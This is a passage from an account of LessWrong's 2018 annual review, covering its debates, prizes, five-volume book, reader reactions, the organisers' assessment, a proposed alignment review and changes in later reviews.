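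The debate continued after the Review. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah's conclusion. *There are no coherence theorems* challenged an earlier step, claiming that coherence arguments of the apple-and-banana kind depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false. One defender of coherence has since said that the only assumption needed is that an agent will avoid making itself worse off by its own standards. But Shah had already accepted that the argument works for an agent that cares about fairly simple things. He objected that this assumes the goals from the start. Coherence arguments can't settle whether training will produce machines that care about outcomes in this way.

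### Local validity

The highest-placed post outside AI was Yudkowsky's *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018). A step in a proof is locally valid if it always leads from true statements to true statements. For example, x = y implies 2x = 2y, but xy = xz doesn't imply y = z, because when x = 0, y = 4 and z = 17, the first equation is true and the second is false. A mathematician can judge either step without knowing what the proof is meant to show.

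Yudkowsky wants people to treat ordinary arguments in the same way. Suppose two people accept the scientific consensus on global warming, and someone offers last summer's hottest day as evidence for it. The first lets this pass because the day was part of a real pattern of record highs. The second objects because they would dismiss one cold day as evidence against global warming. Yudkowsky would trust the second person more, enough to pay at least 5% more for a used car from them.

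The second half of the essay applies the idea to law. If two parties cheat each other, each gets a payoff of 2. If each spends 0.1 on enforcement, they can cooperate and get 2.9 each. This lasts only while both believe that the enforcers would also punish their own friends, so law, like proof, needs people who will apply a rule even when they dislike the result. Yudkowsky feared that such people were becoming rarer, in what he called a "memetic collapse". He saw a warning sign in a potential juror who told a court, "I can be fair to one side but not the other."

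Some reviewers regularly linked to the essay as the standard explanation of its main concept. Ben Pace often thought about it together with his own post on common knowledge. He wrote that Wikipedia's editors can work together without endless debate because they share a simple standard, the verifiable source. As he understood it, the website Arbital had hoped to do the same with verifiable steps of inference.

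The most common complaint was that the essay joins two subjects. One reviewer wanted a page on local validity alone, which they could link to even if the speculations about law turned out to be wrong. Another reader saw a surface resemblance between proofs and laws but no deeper shared mechanism. A more practical worry came from a reviewer who wrote statistics papers with a stricter colleague. When the colleague questioned the reviewer's intuitive leaps, some turned out to be right, some needed a small repair and some were utterly wrong. The reviewer found the questioning useful but thought they would get less done together if the colleague treated each leap as a moral failing.

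The sharpest criticism was of Yudkowsky's claim of a memetic collapse, or cultural decline. A commenter observed that he rejects a single hot day as evidence of global warming but supports this claim with a couple of stories, one of them about an incorruptible judge in a 1962 science-fiction novel. A defender replied that people may state a belief without setting out all their evidence, and that a proper case for this one would take far more space. The commenter then applied the essay's own test by asking whether the defender would say the same on behalf of an opponent.

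*Please Critique Things for the Review!*, written by an organiser, also said that the essay made some unjustified claims, and suggested that the book could print such posts alongside reviews that pointed these out. It cited Eli Tyre's question about whether there had been a memetic collapse at all as a good example of reviewing. The critics seem right that Yudkowsky didn't show there had been one. But the essay's main idea doesn't depend on it, because whether people were fairer in 1962 has no bearing on whether a step in an argument is valid.

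### Other essays on reasoning and cooperation

Pace's "The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge" is about why people who want to act together need common knowledge, and what it takes to create it. In a review of his own post, Pace wrote that he still saw much of the world in these terms.

"Anti-social Punishment" discusses experiments in which players can pay to punish each other. In some places, players punish the people who contribute most to the common pot. In a critical review of his own essay, Sustrik said he still found the phenomenon interesting, but knew of no attempt to replicate it, and that his psychological explanation rested only on introspection.

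In "The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life", Alexander notes that two closely related qualities usually go together but diverge at the extremes. The person with the strongest grip, for example, probably doesn't have the strongest arms. Alexander argues that moral theories likewise agree about everyday cases but disagree wildly about extreme ones. One reviewer didn't find this especially new but valued having a solid reference for it.

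"Babble" divides thinking into producing ideas freely and then pruning the bad ones, and suggests that many people prune too early. One reviewer had found this useful in research sessions, where having no ideas was a sign that "Prune" was too strong. An organiser who had meant to give the post a weak vote reread the series it belongs to and moved it up to the upper middle of their ballot. The terms had already spread by then, and the organisers used them when appealing for more criticism, telling users that in the Review "we're pruning, not babbling".

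## What was done with the results, and did the organisers think it worth the effort?

Authors and reviewers waited until December 2020, more than ten months after the results, for the promised prizes and book.

### The prizes

*The LessWrong 2018 Review* had promised to share $2,000 in author prizes among the top three to five posts. Raymond Arnold, the organiser who posts as Raemon, announced the winners just as the next year's review was starting. Demski and Garrabrant received $200 each for the winning post, "Embedded Agents". Reviewers could win $300, $200 or $100, and Vanessa Kosoy received $300 for reviews of three posts, including "Realism about rationality" and Shah's essay on coherence arguments. Ngo and Shah got $50 each for their part in the discussion. Kosoy earned more than either Demski or Garrabrant, which fits the organisers' wish to show how much reviews mattered.

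One commenter found it silly to let Yudkowsky compete on a site he had founded, and compared it to entering a song contest against Taylor Swift on her fan site. Someone replied that he hadn't come first, and that the Review was meant to find the best work, whoever wrote it. An organiser also apologised because the announcement had linked to a few high-profile reviews and neglected people who had written many, whose work was harder to track down.

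### The book

*The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (Ben Pace, 2020) describes a set of five books called *A Map that Reflects the Territory*. The volumes are titled Epistemology, Agency, Coordination, Curiosity and Alignment. Each measures four inches by six, the size that most test readers had actually read. The set cost $29 including shipping. It contains 41 of the top-voted essays, some of the comments and reviews, and a few extra pieces for context. The contents list has 44 entries.

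Because the book had room for 41 posts instead of the expected 25 or so, a post only had to finish in roughly the top half of the ballot to be included. Noise in the vote was therefore unlikely to keep a leading post out. All of the top 15 are in the book, where Christiano's essay on fast takeoff is titled "Takeoff Speeds".

The noise did matter near the cut-off. "Realism about rationality", which prompted the organisers' favourite review, is missing from the contents list. It would probably have ranked high enough to be included if one voter had not given it −30.

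The editors also departed from the ranking. An organiser later explained that they worked down the results until they ran out of room, skipping anything that didn't suit a book. They left out Larks's survey of the year's alignment research, which was among the top AI posts but was extremely long and would mean little to readers a few years later. They also left out Scott Alexander's post on cryptocurrency, "A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy", although they included the next two on the list of leading non-AI posts. In the Alignment volume, the editors followed Alex Zhu's guide to one of Christiano's research proposals with two pieces in which Yudkowsky disputes the proposal.

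Some buyers objected to the title because it doesn't mention 2018. One thought that a reader who picked up a LessWrong volume called "Alignment" would expect the best posts ever written there on the subject, rather than the best of one year. An organiser replied that they had tried the title "The LessWrong Review 2018" on people, who assumed the book had come out in 2018 and was probably out of date, and who felt they would have to buy each year's volume in order.

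A commenter on *2018 Review* had doubted that many more people would want the book than had voted, and couldn't see the point of it even at 1,000 copies. The team sold 1,000 copies, about 17 for every voter. At $29 each, that is $29,000 before printing and postage. But the organisers had paid for the print run at a loss and thought a profit unlikely, so the sales show that the book had an audience, but not that it was worth the work.

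### An outsider reads it

The book was meant for people who don't follow the site. Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was a fair test reader because he didn't know the forum's vocabulary when he started it.

He liked much of it. Many essays raised points he hadn't thought of, and Coordination was his favourite volume because so many of its essays interested him. He singled out Zvi Mowshowitz's essay on when prediction markets work and Scott Alexander's "Varieties of Argumentative Experience", the latter partly for its examples.

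One of his main complaints was that other essays gave no examples. Demski's "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" seemed to him to suggest a way of making predictions under uncertainty, but without an example he couldn't tell whether it worked or how anyone would test it. He also found some essays good in places but lacking a clear point.

Gasarch also had difficulty with the unfamiliar terms. He collects new words as a hobby, so he partly enjoyed this, but looking them up kept interrupting his reading and sometimes didn't explain them. A search for "Code of the Light", from Yudkowsky's essay on local validity, returned only the essay itself. He emailed Robin Hanson to ask what a "Hansonian death trap" was, and Hanson had never heard of it. Pace had promised that the set was "largely standalone", which seems true of the arguments but less so of the vocabulary.

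Gasarch was least patient with the Alignment volume, about a third of which concerns Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification. By his account, people start with a system they can trust, perhaps a human, and amplify it, for instance by giving it longer to think or by running several copies. They then train a new system to match the result while making sure it too is trustworthy, and repeat these steps to get increasingly capable systems. Gasarch thought this might work and wanted the writers to stop debating and try it. LessWrong users who read a draft of his review told him that the AI of the time wasn't capable enough.

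He then asked how long people should argue about a method they can't yet try. He accepted that such work can be worthwhile early, because research on quantum computing had taught people about physics and computation before anyone had a useful machine, but he didn't see a similar benefit in these essays. An alignment researcher could answer that waiting until the method can be tried would leave little time to find its flaws, but a newcomer to the book would need that explained.

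### The organisers' own assessment

Arnold had published an assessment in February 2020, a month after the vote and long before the book existed. He discussed each of his goals for the Review in turn and thought it had been worth doing and worth repeating, with some caveats.

He thought the Review had done a decent job of identifying the best posts. He thought the biggest help was the simple requirement that somebody had used a post and was willing to endorse it. He was less happy with the vote, which did not separate usefulness from prestige, and wanted to ask about them separately next time.

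Arnold expected most of the value to come from better long-term incentives for authors, which he also found hardest to measure. He expected that a decade of such reviews would leave LessWrong with demonstrably better reasoning. As a nominated author, he had found it rewarding to learn that some of his posts had had a lasting effect on people. He knew of at least four people who had deliberately updated a post for the Review, but two of them were on the team, including Arnold himself. His count suggests that most of the rethinking went into self-reviews rather than changes to the posts, although Pace had written that "many authors" had updated theirs.

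Arnold couldn't point to any debate that the Review had settled. He thought disagreements take "an absurdly long time" to resolve even when everyone is trying in good faith. The vote had at least shown how controversial each post was, which he considered a good place to start.

The team had also hoped to learn how to evaluate blog posts. Arnold found that some posts benefited from philosophical argument and others from a statistical check of the papers they relied on. Claims about the world were the hardest to deal with. He still hoped that someone would investigate whether there had been a "memetic collapse", as Yudkowsky had claimed, but admitted that the team hadn't offered enough to make that much work worthwhile. A few people had written most of the reviews. He noted that the strength of internet forums is that they make intellectual work feel like play, and that reviewing hadn't felt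 that way.

He had wanted users to feel that they shared responsibility for the site's ideas. He had come to feel this more strongly himself, but he couldn't say whether the others had.

The exercise also helped him see how the site was doing. Looking back at 2017, he could find only about five authors besides Yudkowsky whose work particularly excited him, whereas the 2018 ballot featured about 40 authors. He thought alignment researchers had gone from almost no common language to several schools of thought with clear introductions, and that this alone justified relaunching LessWrong. Some users felt the alignment posts didn't quite count, because they were hard to follow and belonged to a partly separate site.

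He thought 75 posts was about the right number of contenders for the Review, but more than anyone could think about at once. One idea was to give each user ten posts at random and let them review and vote at the same time. He reasoned that few people could write ten serious reviews, but most could think about ten posts for long enough to vote.

Much of Arnold's evidence was his own experience of taking part, and he had put more into the Review than almost anyone. When the sceptic who doubted the book asked whether the Review had been worth it, a more cautious colleague answered that it was "not obvious that it was worth it, but still quite possible". The Review had immediately demanded a lot from the team and the community, while many of the benefits would come slowly and be hard to measure. The colleague wanted a thorough assessment straight away and another in about a year, before the team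 committed to a second round.

The sceptic had also asked what failure would have looked like. The colleague called the questions excellent but didn't name a result that would have counted as failure. Without one, the team could always explain a disappointing outcome by saying the benefits hadn't arrived yet.

### A separate review for alignment

During the nominations, Pace wrote in *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review* that alignment posts with no bearing on human reasoning didn't need to go through the Review, and that the team would probably create another way to review them. Arnold later proposed an Alignment Review alongside the LessWrong one. It could cover work published anywhere, and he said it would be a fine outcome if the most important progress turned out to have happened outside the Alignment Forum.

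A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected to that part of the plan. They said the field was roughly divided between people who thought like MIRI and everyone else, and that the Forum mostly represented the first group. CHAI had about ten graduate students as well as professors and engineers, but only two of its people could reasonably be called part of the Forum. The researcher could name only Christiano from OpenAI's safety team and only Ngo from DeepMind's.

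The two groups disagreed about what counted as good work, so the researcher expected one side's ratings of the other to be of little help in judging which work was useful. The researcher compared the plan to having biologists decide which physics papers to publish. Newcomers might still believe the ratings and use them to choose where to work, because there was no other public evaluation of these groups' safety research.

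Another commenter found this strange, arguing that if people who think like MIRI find something valuable in a DeepMind paper, they help each other by pointing it out. The commenter added that anything said in public can mislead a non-expert, and that the right response is to present counterarguments. The researcher did not object to recommending papers, but doubted that it would happen much and was more worried about rankings and critical reviews. The researcher also said that counterarguments take a long time to make and that, in the researcher's experience, people rarely leave the first worldview they adopt.

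Arnold replied that being judged by other people's standards is a normal part of science. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, ranks charities by goals that most of them don't share. But he accepted much of the objection. He preferred a review that recruited people from across the field, perhaps through a short survey for those who dislike arguing online, and he was wary of publishing a ranked list. The researcher would have supported a representative body but expected most outsiders to decide the review wasn't worth their time.

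The harder problem for Arnold's plan was getting busy people at other organisations to take part, which neither changing the questions nor hiding the ranking would do. One suggestion was to give each organisation a fixed number of votes. The researcher pointed out that the few people who did take part would then cast most of those votes, and that their views were closer to MIRI's than their colleagues' were.

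Three years later, the team was still asking people to review alignment posts so that it could work out what a proper alignment review would look like. Shah doubted that reviewers would catch errors authors had missed, and expected them to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the research was worth doing. Arnold thought even a few careful reviews would be useful, and that people could build the habit from year to year.

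### What later reviews changed

LessWrong's guide to its annual review describes a process that still closely resembles the 2018 one, with about two weeks of choosing candidates, a month of reviewing and two weeks of voting. Users no longer have to write nominations, because two preliminary votes are enough to put a post forward. A post also needs at least one written review to reach the final vote, a requirement that the organisers dropped in the 2018 Review.

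They also let more people vote. In the 2019 Review, users with less than 1,000 karma could take part, which made little difference to the top posts. It mattered more the following year. Voters with at least 1,000 karma put four posts close together at the top, while the full electorate gave a landslide to microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19. The team gave high-karma users' votes triple weight when it combined the two groups, and microCOVID still won.

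Prizes for the 2019 Review were late again, arriving more than ten months after the results. But the team announced the 2020 prizes within three weeks of the results, and in the 2021 Review it began paying people while they were still reviewing. In *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023), Arnold reported $4,425 in awards so far and said he aimed to give at least $50 to $100 for any review that showed some effort. This dealt with a complaint from the first year that reviewers could not know whether a review would earn anything.

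The team made books for the 2018, 2019 and 2020 reviews, then stopped. It later began giving winning posts specially illustrated pages on the site.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can, borrowed the format and much of the code from the LessWrong team in December 2021. The Forum's first review covered everything published before 2021, and anyone who already had an account could vote. It kept the rule that only reviewed posts reached the final vote, and it awarded $12,500 in prizes.

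LessWrong's most recent completed review covered posts from 2024. According to the *voting results for the 2024 review*, published in February 2026, 363 people voted. That is about six times as many as in the 2018 Review, though wider eligibility explains some of the increase. The number of reviewers grew more slowly, from 39 to 94, and the final ballot grew from 75 posts to 196, so both years had roughly one reviewer for every two posts.
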